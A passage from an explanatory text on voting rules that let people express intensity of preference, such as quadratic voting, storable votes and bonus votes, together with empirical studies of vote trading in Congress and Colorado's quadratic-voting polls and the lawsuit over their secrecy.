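The economist Dennis Mueller suggested in 1973 giving each voter 1,000 points to divide in this way. Casella and Macé recount that Charles Laine re-examined the idea in 1977 and rejected it, because the best way to divide the points depends on exactly how each extra point changes a voter's chance of winning. Later schemes simplify the voter's choice but do not remove this difficulty.

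### Equal credits at a quadratic price

Quadratic voting with credits, which legislators in Colorado have tried, keeps the price rule from the version with money but gives everyone the same amount to spend. Suppose each voter has one credit, divisible into fractions, to spend on *K* issues. Casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*² credits, so the voter's choices must satisfy

*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*ₖ² = 1

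Call the voter's stake in an issue *x*, and suppose that each vote raises the chance of winning by *q*. As with money, a small addition to *v* brings *q·x* for every unit added and costs 2*v*, so the last bit of credit spent on an issue brings a benefit of *q·x*/(2*v*) per credit. If this were higher on one issue than on another, the voter could gain by moving credits to it. The best division makes it equal on all issues, so votes must be proportional to stakes. The budget then determines how many votes that is:

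votes on an issue = *x* / √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₖ²)

A voter with one credit and stakes of 3 on one issue and 4 on another would cast 0.6 and 0.8 votes. These are the stakes divided by 5, the square root of 3² + 4². With 100 credits, the same voter would cast 6 and 8 votes.

The derivation assumes that preferences are separable and that voters can divide their credits finely. Its most doubtful assumption is that each vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning, on every issue and however many votes the voter has already cast. Someone who expects one issue to be close and another to be a landslide should put more credits on the close one. Casella and Macé suggest that voters may overlook such subtleties and behave as the formula predicts, but when they wrote, nobody had rigorously analysed what happens when all voters choose strategically across several issues.

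Credits remove one weakness of paying with money. Because *q* drops out of the formula, people who overestimate their influence by the same factor on every issue vote exactly as they would if they judged it correctly.

### What equal budgets do to the committee of three

For the side with more at stake to win, the square root in the formula must also be about the same for everyone. In the committee of three, it differs widely. Legislators 1 and 2 each gain 5 from one project and lose 2 from the other, so their square root is 5.39. Legislator 3 loses 2 from each, so that square root is 2.83.

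| Votes on project A | With projects A and B | With a third project, C |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 0.93 for | 0.93 for |
| Legislator 2 | 0.37 against | 0.37 against |
| Legislator 3 | 0.71 against | 0.37 against |
| Result | Fails by 0.15 | Passes by 0.19 |

With only two projects, A fails although it would raise total welfare by 1, and B fails by the same margin. Legislators 2 and 3 would each lose 2 from A, but legislator 3 casts almost twice as many votes against it because he or she has little else to spend credits on.

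Project C is worth about 4.58 to legislator 3 and nothing to the others. It raises legislator 3's square root to 5.39, the same as everyone else's. Legislator 3 now spends 72 per cent of the budget on C, and A passes even though nobody's gain or loss from A has changed.

A shrewd legislator 3 would cast only a tiny fraction of a vote for C, which is enough to pass it because nobody opposes it, and use the rest of the budget to defeat A and B. The formula gives a different allocation because it is based on the assumption that a vote is equally useful on every issue.

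Equal budgets in effect divide each person's stakes by that person's square root before adding them up. By this measure, A is worth −0.15 to the original committee and ought to fail. Lalley and Weyl use a similar standard when they assume that society has distributed the credits fairly and that the best outcome has the highest total value in credits. That standard suits people who think everyone's concerns should carry the same total weight.

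Voting on more issues helps if people's total stakes differ only by chance. Suppose every stake is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and a person's total is measured as the square root of the sum of their squared stakes. The standard deviation of this total is about 24 per cent of its average with four issues, but less than 5 per cent with 100. Few voters would want to study 100 issues, though, and people who have more at stake on nearly everything would still have too little influence.

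### Storable votes

Under storable votes, each voter has a fixed stock of votes and can cast as many of them as they like on any decision. Each vote cast uses up one from the stock, no matter how many go to the same decision. Alessandra Casella proposed the rule in 2005 for committees that meet repeatedly, so that members could save votes for later meetings. Rafael Hortala-Vallve independently developed a very similar rule. Both resemble cumulative voting, used in some American local elections, in which people have as many votes as there are seats to fill and can give several to one candidate.

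Suppose each legislator in the committee of three has two votes. Legislator 1 casts both for A, and legislator 2 casts both for B. If legislator 3 casts one against each, both projects pass two to one. Legislator 3 does better by casting both votes against one project, which produces a tie that is settled by a coin toss. If legislator 3 picks that project at random, nobody can gain by voting differently. Each project then passes 75 per cent of the time, and expected total welfare is 1.5, compared with 0 under sincere majority voting and 2 under the logroll.

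But the same votes are also an equilibrium with the more expensive projects, where expected total welfare is −1.5. Under quadratic voting with equal credits, legislators who follow the formula reject both projects in both versions, even when the projects would raise total welfare. In this committee, neither rule separates projects that raise total welfare from those that lower it.

*A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) adapts storable votes to large electorates. In such electorates, voters who can move all their votes will generally put them all on their top priority, so their ballots contain no information about their views on the other issues. Casella and Gelman therefore give each voter one regular vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add to any proposal. When preferences follow a similar general pattern across proposals, each voter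 should add the bonus vote to the proposal they care about most.

The bonus vote gives people more influence on their top priority, but other people's bonus votes reduce their influence on other proposals. If the bonus vote counts for too much, this loss outweighs the gain. Suppose there are four proposals, opinion on each is evenly balanced, and intensities are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. By Casella and Gelman's formula, a bonus vote worth one regular vote makes the average voter's gain over a coin toss 5.8 per cent larger than under majority rule, while a bonus vote worth four regular votes makes it 1.7 per cent smaller.

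These are percentages of a very small amount. With 10,000 such voters, each has about a 50.4 per cent chance of getting their way on any proposal under majority rule. The two sides have almost the same total at stake, so it hardly matters which one wins, and the gain per person from any voting rule shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

The bonus vote helps more when nobody knows in advance how popular each proposal will be. In that case, it raises expected welfare whatever its weight. With the same four proposals and a bonus vote worth one regular vote, the gain over a coin toss is 12 per cent larger than under majority rule, even in a very large electorate.

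The case for bonus votes is strongest when the two sides are equal in number but one cares more. Majority rule then does no better than a coin toss, while bonus votes favour the side with more at stake, provided that, at any level of intensity, more voters on that side feel at least that strongly. This situation may not be rare. Casella and Gelman cite John Matsusaka's study of more than 800 California ballot propositions from 1912 to 1989, which found that voters were typically split about equally.

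Lalley and Weyl object that a constant price per vote lets the people who care most intensely decide. That is a serious problem when people can keep buying votes, but with equal stocks nobody can cast more votes in total than anyone else, and the regular votes further limit the effect of concentrating votes on one issue. The bonus vote is still a crude measure, because someone with 10 at stake on one proposal and 9 on another has to treat the second as if it hardly mattered.

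Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) tested the bonus vote with field data in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, total welfare rose in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. When both sides cared equally, the effect was smaller and less consistent, but still positive on balance.

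If a committee votes on one issue at a time, the chair might also try to get opponents to use up their votes by putting certain issues first. Casella and Macé report that in two models of this problem, the chair gained some advantage but the other members lost little.

### Groups that always lose

A permanent minority has nothing to offer in a logroll, but with a fixed budget of votes it can sometimes win by giving up on some issues and concentrating its votes on others.

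Suppose three members of a committee disagree with the other two on all four issues before them, and each member has four storable votes. The majority has 12 votes and the minority has eight. If the majority casts three votes on every issue, the minority can cast four on each of two issues and win both. But if the majority correctly guesses which two, it can cast five votes on each of them and one on each of the others, and win all four issues.

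The minority must therefore concentrate its votes on some issues without letting the majority predict which ones. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, compare this to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields without knowing each other's plans. A group whose members can talk to each other acts like a single commander, but if they cannot talk, each member is more like a lieutenant who has to guess what the others on the same side will do.

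Casella and colleagues tested both versions in the laboratory. Participants did not follow the theory's equilibrium strategies, but the minority won as often as the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to participants understanding the basic logic, including the minority's need to concentrate its votes.

In the model, everyone has the same amount at stake on every issue, so when two people defeat three, total welfare falls. Casella and Macé explain that the case for these victories is fairness, because when the same people lose every time, majority rule leaves them with no effective vote, however strongly or weakly they feel.

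### A theorem about linked decisions

Casella's work on storable votes led Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein to ask whether a budget could produce the best decision almost every time. They proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that it can if there are enough similar decisions.

In one example, two voters choose between two options. Each voter prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If the voters disagree and only one has a preference of strength 2, that voter's option should win. Asking the voters how strongly they care would not work, because both would always answer 2.

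Now suppose that they face 100 such decisions and must report each of the four possible preferences exactly 25 times. A voter who claims a 2 where the truth is 1 must report a 1 somewhere else. This swap would gain them influence where they care less and lose it where they care more, so voters do best by being as truthful as the quotas allow. Someone who has 27 preferences of one kind must misreport two of them, but the share of preferences that voters must misreport shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

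Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for a wide range of problems, including bargaining over a sale, and show that the most any group can gain by colluding also shrinks towards zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, and the theorem still holds.

But to set the quotas, the organiser must know how often each person has each kind of preference. Preferences must also be independent across people and decisions, and the result is exact only as the number of decisions approaches infinity. Casella and Macé admire the theorem but say it was not meant for practical use. Storable votes and quadratic voting offer weaker guarantees, but the organiser can set them up without knowing anything about voters' preferences.

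### Four California propositions

How well these simpler rules work depends on people's preferences. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, studied this with four measures that were being prepared for California's November 2016 ballot. The proposals were to restore bilingual classes in state schools, make police check immigration status and report undocumented immigrants, make teachers wait five years instead of two for tenure, and require a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

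In May 2016, 647 Californians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said how they would vote on each of the four measures, then divided 100 points among them to show how important each was. The researchers randomly assigned about half to each voting rule and, after excluding people who had not answered properly, kept 306 for storable votes and 313 for quadratic voting. To give the votes some consequence, they promised $250 to an organisation working for any measure that passed.

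The storable votes group received one bonus vote each, equal in weight to a regular vote. The quadratic voting group had a simplified choice.

| Votes the participant could choose | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four blue votes | 1 | 4 |
| Three green votes | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Two yellow votes | 1.5 | 3 |
| One red vote | 2 | 2 |

Each vote had to go to a different measure. This is close to quadratic voting with a budget of four credits, which would give weights of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2.

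Participants used both rules imperfectly. About 74 per cent gave the bonus vote to the measure with the most points. Under quadratic voting, 40 per cent chose the single red vote, although it was the best choice in theory for only 24 per cent.

Neither storable votes nor quadratic voting changed the outcome of any measure. The closest result was on the immigration measure. In the quadratic voting group, it failed by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. In the storable votes group, it failed under both majority rule and storable votes, even though its supporters had given it more points in total than its opponents.

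One result per measure is little evidence of how the rules would usually perform, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates for each group by drawing participants at random, allowing repeats. They ran the simulations with participants' actual votes, the votes a statistical model of their behaviour predicted, the votes the theory recommended, and a half-random mixture. They also simulated the two groups combined, but without the actual votes, because each participant had used only one of the new rules.

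The table shows averages across these kinds of behaviour. A welfare score of 100 per cent means that the side with more points wins every measure, and 0 is the expected score if coin tosses decided each measure.

| Simulation | Welfare under majority rule | Welfare under the new rule | Minority wins at least one measure | Share of those cases where welfare falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes, own group | 71% | 85% | 35% | 11% |
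| Quadratic voting, own group | 94% | 98% | 30% | 31% |
| Storable votes, combined groups | 89% | 94% | 18% | 14% |
| Quadratic voting, combined groups | 89% | 97% | 34% | 13% |

Both rules produced higher average welfare than majority rule under every kind of behaviour, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The fairest comparison between the two rules uses the combined groups, because majority rule happened to work much better in the group that used quadratic voting. In the combined groups, quadratic voting produced more minority victories than the other rule, but many of them raised welfare only slightly.

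The results with participants' actual votes were less reassuring. When the minority won at least one measure, total welfare fell in 28 per cent of cases under storable votes and 36 per cent under quadratic voting. In the quadratic voting group, adding a regular vote on every measure cut the average share of elections with a minority victory from 30 to 19 per cent, and the share of those elections that lowered welfare from 31 to 18 per cent. Average welfare barely changed.

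Misusing the rules did little damage overall. When simulated participants placed their extra weight at random, average welfare was the same as under majority rule. In the combined simulations where the minority won at least one measure, storable votes also reduced inequality in how much voters got of what they wanted in 75 per cent of cases, and quadratic voting did so in 85 per cent.

The study cannot show whether equal budgets correctly treat people with different total stakes, because it gave everyone the same 100 points and measured welfare with those points. In the committee of three, the same method would have recorded legislator 3 as caring as much overall as legislators 1 and 2. The participants also had little personally at stake, and no campaign organised them. Lalley and Weyl advised against using quadratic voting in politics before more small-scale trials.

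### How trading returns

Quadratic voting with credits gives people a new reason to trade. In an example from Casella and Macé, two voters agree on two issues but have different priorities. Each plans to spend four credits on their top priority, which buys two votes. If each instead spends one credit on each issue, each issue still gets two votes, and each voter saves two credits to use elsewhere.

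The saving comes from the rising price. Storable votes do not create this incentive, because a vote costs the same whoever casts it.

People who disagree can save credits too. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes five voters, three who plan to cast seven, five and one votes for an option and two who plan to cast nine and one against it, leaving a net total of three in favour. The result would be the same if only two of the supporters voted, one casting two votes and the other casting one. Nobody would spend more credits than before, and most would spend fewer. The paper also extends the exchange between allies to larger groups and longer chains of swaps. The researchers expect such opportunities to exist in almost every real vote, since people's priorities rarely match exactly.

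With equal credits, projects A and B each failed by 0.15 votes. Legislators 1 and 2 can bring back the original logroll by agreeing to stop opposing each other's projects and each spend their whole budget on their own project. Each project then gets one vote in favour and legislator 3's 0.71 against, so both pass, in both the cheaper and the more expensive version. Welfare changes as it does in the ordinary logroll, but neither trader has to vote against their own view.

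In a large electorate, a few people trading favours may not matter. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, used California's Proposition 8 as a model to estimate how many people would have to collude to do serious harm when voters pay money for votes on a single question. Members of a colluding group consider what each vote is worth to the whole group, so a group of ten buys ten times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

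Between three and seven colluders could be enough if they are the most extreme voters on the side likely to lose, stay loyal and escape notice. If members can break their promises, the group needs nearly 100, because each must have enough at stake to want to keep to the plan. If other voters suspect a conspiracy, they expect a closer result and buy more votes themselves. In that case, Weyl calculates that 100 colluders would raise the expected welfare loss from 0.058 to about 0.5 per cent, and that roughly 1,000 would be needed to do significant damage.

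These figures assume that a few people have extremely strong preferences. If the strength of preferences has a firm upper limit, even two or three unsuspected colluders might succeed. The 2017 published version, also called *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, concludes that broken promises and other voters' reactions deter collusion except on a very large scale, but states that its analysis relies on unproved conjectures.

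Credits make a small conspiracy less dangerous because its members cannot buy unlimited votes. If everyone has 100 credits, nobody can cast more than ten votes on an issue, so 1,000 colluders can cast at most 10,000, which is not many in a state with millions of voters.

A large, disciplined party is a greater threat. Suppose its members agree on 16 issues, but each cares about only one, with equal numbers caring about each. If they voted independently, each member would spend their whole budget on the issue they cared about. If the party persuades them to spread their credits evenly instead, it gets four times as many votes on every issue. In general, this strategy multiplies the party's votes on each issue by the square root of the number of issues. An unorganised group of the same size, with equally varied priorities, would lose to the party on all 16.

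Georgescu and colleagues regard complete ballot secrecy as the main protection. With secret ballots, party members who care about only one issue would be free to spend all their credits on it.

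## Evidence from working legislatures

A roll call shows how legislators voted, but not what they wanted or promised each other. After the original deal in the committee of three, the record shows legislators 1 and 2 voting for both projects and legislator 3 voting against both. The record would look the same if legislators 1 and 2 had liked both projects, or after the deal over the more expensive projects, which lowered total welfare instead of raising it.

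To detect vote trading, researchers have to estimate how legislators would have voted without it and rule out other reasons for voting differently. The studies of legislatures described here offer evidence that legislators trade votes, and one also examines what happens to the careers of those who seem to do it. None of them measures the effect of trading on welfare, which would also require working out what each law was worth to everyone it affected.

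Legislators rarely announce vote trades. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, explain that helping a political opponent can anger a legislator's own voters and allies, so both partners have reason to keep the trade secret. This secrecy also prevents either partner from complaining in public if the other breaks a promise.

### Votes that matter more to a colleague

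Legislators lose least by trading away votes on issues they care little about, so several researchers have looked for trades in those votes. Thomas Stratmann's *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (1992) examined amendments to the 1985 farm bill in the House of Representatives, where trading seemed likely, and found statistical signs that members with different farm interests supported each other's programmes. A district that grows peanuts, for example, gains little from support for sugar, so its representative's vote for sugar could be part of a trade. But the representative might also vote for sugar without any deal, out of sympathy for farmers in general or for fear that cutting one programme would endanger the rest.

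Stratmann's *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (1995) also focused on a few votes. As Guerrero and Matter note, this approach requires detailed knowledge of the bills and legislators, and the researcher has to suspect a trade before looking for it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how common trading is.

Cohen and Malloy's *Friends in High Places* (2014) looked instead at US senators who had attended the same university. These senators tended to vote alike, and the effect was about 60 per cent as large as the effect of their states' interests. They treated a vote as relevant to a senator if the senator's home state had at least one publicly traded company in the industry concerned. They saw signs of logrolling when a bill mattered to a senator's fellow alumni in the Senate but not to the senator's own state. The presence of an industry is a rough measure of what a senator cares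 about, since many important questions have no obvious connection to an industry.

People who attended the same university may also vote alike because they have similar opinions. *Logrolling in Congress* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, 2023) tried to separate the two explanations using about 2.5 million votes by members of the House between 2005 and 2015. It counted two members as connected if they had graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. The House often votes several times on one bill, so the researchers could compare a member's votes on the same bill as the number of their connections on each side changed.

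Members were more likely to vote the way most of their connections did, whether yes or no. The effect was about a seventh as large as that of the party leadership. The comparison rules out a shared opinion of the whole bill as the explanation, but old classmates could still agree about a particular amendment.

Battaglini and colleagues looked for trading by testing whether members followed their connections more when they had less at stake themselves. They identified each member's main issue from the bills the member had sponsored. The table gives the effect of connections on yes votes, in standardised units so that variables can be compared.

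| | Vote matters to the party leadership | Vote does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vote concerns the member's main issue | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Vote concerns another issue | 0.012 | 0.126 |

The largest effect is about 55 times the smallest, which Battaglini and colleagues take as evidence of logrolling. Much of that gap may come from standardising the effects, because a standardised effect depends on how often a situation arises as well as on how people behave when it does. Only about 1 per cent of votes concerned a member's main issue. That rarity alone would make the standardised effect roughly a tenth as large as on other votes, even if members followed their connections just as closely. In the right-hand column, the effects for the two kinds of issue differ by a factor of about 14, so rarity could account for most of that difference.

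The gap between the two columns is harder to explain that way, but it could still arise without trading. When party leaders are united, most members follow them, which leaves friends little influence. A member who knows nothing about a subject may also follow the advice of a friend who knows more, which produces the same voting record as doing the friend a favour.

### Favours that go both ways

A favour is more likely to be part of a trade if the other person returns it. Guerrero and Matter searched for returned favours in more than 9 million votes that members of Congress cast over 40 years. Their method has four steps:

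1. They use lopsided votes to place each legislator on a single political scale. A legislator has little reason to trade when the result is not in doubt, so they assume that these votes are sincere.
2. They use the scale to predict votes that were decided by a margin of five or fewer. If a legislator was unlikely to vote yes but did so anyway, they count the vote as a deviation.
3. They treat the sponsors and co-sponsors of the bill as the people who benefited from the deviation.
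4. They check whether any of those people deviated in return on a bill that the first legislator had sponsored or co-sponsored.

Some deviations will match up by accident, so the researchers compared the real pattern with 10,000 simulations in which legislators deviated at random. Legislators returned favours slightly more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is the result of chance and 1 is the maximum, the Senate averaged 0.019 and the House 0.008. Even these averages exclude the method's settings that showed no effect.

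| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one apparent trade | 37% | 31% |
| Bills affected | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Apparent trades as a share of all votes | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Share of apparent trades that crossed party lines | 63% | 42% |

Senators serve six-year terms and representatives two-year terms, so senators have more time to build trust and return favours, which fits the theory of repeated dealing. The typical gap between a favour and its return was more than four years in both chambers.

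The figures in the table could be too high or too low. Guerrero and Matter say they cannot tell whether any particular pair of votes was a real trade. Their method also misses deals to block bills, deals among larger groups, bargains within a single bill and favours that legislators do each other before a vote.

Predicting votes from a single political scale may also lead the method to count trades that never happened. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both come from dairy states and each sponsors a bill to help dairy farmers. If each votes for the other's bill when the scale predicts a no vote, the method counts this as a trade, although both may have voted sincerely. The random simulations do not rule this out, because legislators with a shared interest do not deviate from the predictions at random.

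Trading within and between parties seems to have declined sharply in the last few Congresses studied, up to 2015. The parties had moved further apart by then, and Guerrero and Matter suggest that disputes inside the Republican Party made cooperation harder. Congress had also given up earmarks for local projects, which had long helped party leaders assemble majorities. The study cannot separate these causes.

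All these studies infer intensity from what legislators do, but research on the European Union can draw on interviews in which experts estimated what each government wanted on an issue and how much it cared. Aksoy's *Institutional Arrangements and Logrolling* (2012) examines how the EU's rules affect its members' opportunities to trade. Such interviews come closer to measuring the payoffs in the committee's table, but they record experts' judgments of a government's priorities, which a government that bargains well may exaggerate.

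### What traders seem to gain

If legislators trade away votes they care little about, they should get more of what they do care about. Battaglini and colleagues tested this by mapping who supported whom. They recorded support whenever a member voted the same way as a connected colleague on that colleague's main issue, unless both had the same main issue. Each member's score depended on how much support they received, including support from friends of friends.

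More than 90 per cent of these relationships went both ways. This is weaker evidence of vote trading than it seems, because the measure counts any matching vote as support. Two members who usually agree will appear to support each other even if they never make a deal.

Members with high scores were no better at getting their own bills through Congress, either at the time or in the next Congress, but they were more likely to be promoted. Battaglini and colleagues counted someone as promoted if they joined a powerful committee or chaired a committee for the first time, entered the party leadership, or moved to the Senate or the executive branch. About one member in eight was promoted after each Congress. The chance of promotion was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional point on the score. The result was almost the same when the score measured support given instead of support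 received.

The researchers suggest that members show loyalty by voting with their friends, who repay them by backing them for higher office. If so, members may be trading votes for help with their careers rather than for votes on other bills, and their constituents may gain little. Sociability or ambition may instead explain both the voting and the promotions. The study compares each member across Congresses, which removes the effect of lasting traits but not of growing ambition.

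Trading could still benefit a district despite the lack of a measured gain in effectiveness. The effectiveness measure tracks the bills a member sponsors, so it would miss a road that the member got into someone else's bill or a harmful measure that the member helped to defeat.

### Earmarks before and after the ban

Earmarks are better documented than promises, because the law or its accompanying documents list the projects. In *Greasing the Wheels* (2004), the political scientist Diana Evans studied how congressional leaders used earmarks to win votes for broader legislation. Members who received projects in highway bills were more likely to support the leaders' position. This is some of the most direct evidence that local benefits help pass bills, though leaders may also have favoured members who were already inclined to support them.

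Earmarks already had a bad reputation, and it worsened in 2005 when the California congressman Randy Cunningham admitted taking bribes from defence contractors he had helped to obtain government money. Congress stopped using earmarks in 2011, although members could still press government agencies to fund projects in their districts. Earmarks returned in 2021 under new names and stricter rules. Members had to publish their requests and declare that they had no financial interest in them. Businesses could not receive the money, and the total could not exceed 1 per cent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

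The first spending law under the new rules, for fiscal year 2022, earmarked about $9 billion for nearly 5,000 projects. Congress left earmarks out of the stopgap law that covered most of fiscal year 2025 but included them again in spending laws for 2026.

Earmarks have not led Congress to pass spending laws on time. The laws for fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024 all included earmarks, and all passed months after the fiscal year had begun. Congress often missed the deadline before the ban too. These delays are consistent with Evans's finding, because a project may win one member's vote without settling a dispute between the parties. The bills might also have taken even longer without earmarks.

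It is also hard to say whether earmarks raise spending. If Congress has already fixed an agency's budget, an earmark only determines where some of the money goes, so abolishing earmarks saves nothing by itself. Earmarks could still raise spending indirectly by helping an expensive bill pass, as we would expect from Tullock's township example. Comparing the years before and after 2011 cannot settle this, because Congress also agreed to limit spending that year for other reasons. Even a reliable estimate of the extra spending would not measure the loss in welfare, which depends on what the projects are worth.

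### A Colorado caucus ranks its bills

Colorado's legislators have tried to register how strongly they care about bills without trading votes. In 2019, bills costing more than $120 million in total were competing for the $40 million that the state had set aside for new programmes. Party leaders usually chose among such bills. The Colorado Sun reports that Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had tried to give other members more say the year before. Each House Democrat could vote for 15 bills, but the votes didn't show which of the 15 a member wanted most, and they produced what Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

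A mutual friend introduced Hansen to Glen Weyl, and the House Democrats agreed to try quadratic voting. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, each of the 41 members received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills.

No member spent all their credits on one bill, and many spread them thinly because the first vote for each bill took only one credit. A member who cast a single vote for each of 100 bills would have had almost no effect on the ranking, since nearly every bill's total would have risen by one vote. Hansen said members cast some extra votes for the bills they wanted most but did not simply back their own bills.

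A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and The Colorado Sun reports that five of the top ten concerned health care. Two of the year's most important proposals, one to legalise sports betting and one to ask voters to end taxpayer refunds permanently, did much worse. Hansen thought members had sensibly saved their credits because both were certain to go ahead. If he is right, the ranking reflected both how strongly members cared and where they thought a vote was likely to matter, as the theory of quadratic voting with several issues predicts.

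The ranking was advisory, and the leaders funded a low-ranked bill to improve sales tax collection because they thought it too important to drop. After combining the House list with one from the Senate, Democrats funded more than 40 bills, partly by reducing the cost of lower priorities. A ranking by votes alone could not have determined which bills to fund, because one expensive bill can use up the money for several cheaper ones that members want almost as much.

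Hansen acknowledged that many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received money under any procedure. Senate Democrats, worried about computer problems, had ranked their favourite bills instead of using quadratic voting. Their appropriations chair, Rachel Zenzinger, told The Colorado Sun that this was simpler and led to a similar outcome. The two lists do not show which method works better, since different people made them and House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House. Nobody measured whether quadratic voting led to better laws.

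### From experiment to routine

House Democrats used quadratic voting again in 2021, and Senate Democrats joined them. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* says they had more than 80 bills to consider and $50 million to spend. Senate Republicans held a poll in 2022, and both Democratic caucuses held polls again in 2023. RadicalxChange, a foundation Weyl helped start, provided the software and advice, so it had an interest in presenting the experiment as a success.

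Some state agencies also adopted the method. A group of ten public and private organisations used it to choose among 19 proposals on behavioural health, and strongly supported creating a new state agency, which the governor later endorsed. In other cases, the governor's office did not follow the results, which disappointed some participants. The city council of Gramado, Brazil, has also used quadratic voting to set priorities for the year and to agree on tax amendments.

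As the polls became routine in Colorado, some legislators began to blame them for the failure of their bills. In KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), State Senator Kerry Donovan describes a bill to spend $3 million a year investigating the causes of wildfires. The Senate passed it unanimously, but it never received another hearing in the House. Donovan believed a low ranking was the only logical explanation.

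If so, the poll worked as its designers intended. A unanimous vote shows that everyone prefers passing a bill to passing nothing, but not that anyone prefers it to the other bills competing for the same money. Donovan, however, could not find out which colleagues had ranked the bill low, or why.

Hansen explained in KUNC's *Secret survey results reveal top bills at state Capitol* (2023) that higher-ranked bills usually came up for a vote earlier, which improved their chances. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called the poll just "a data point". Highly ranked bills did pass more often, which fits both views, because popular bills would probably have done so without a poll. In 2023 the legislature created an "In God We Trust" licence plate even though Democrats had ranked the bill at the bottom.

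### The dispute over secret ballots

The polls were anonymous, and RadicalxChange deleted each member's ballot after adding up the votes. Hansen told KUNC that this protected members from pressure by their colleagues. Lobbyists still knew when the poll would take place and, according to Donovan, sent members personal e-mails beforehand.

In July 2023, the non-profit Public Trust Institute and a citizen, David Fornof, sued the legislature. Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) found that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open meetings law. Legislators had argued that the polls decided nothing, because every bill still needed public hearings and votes. Judge David Goldberg ruled that the law covers the process of making policy as well as the final decision. He said the public was entitled to know how representatives ranked bills, partly because a ranking might reveal their "trading relationships"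 with colleagues.

In the order, the judge called quadratic voting useful and lawful, provided that the legislature uses it openly. But open ballots make it easier for members to enforce deals over their credits.

Colorado's Democrats switched to an optional online survey in April 2024, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). The survey asked members to pick a limited number of bills in each of three categories: tax credits, bills that needed less than $200,000 and bills that needed more. The results included members' names. Five of the more expensive bills tied for first place among senators, much like the ties that had led Hansen to try quadratic voting.

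Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* reports that the new process replaced quadratic voting. The legislature also passed a bill that year changing the open meetings law (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *Final Fiscal Note*, 2024). According to Kiowa County Press, the bill exempted written and electronic communications among legislators from parts of the law. That may have made private polling easier to defend, but there is no sign that the caucuses went back to quadratic voting. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* dates the project to 2019–2023.
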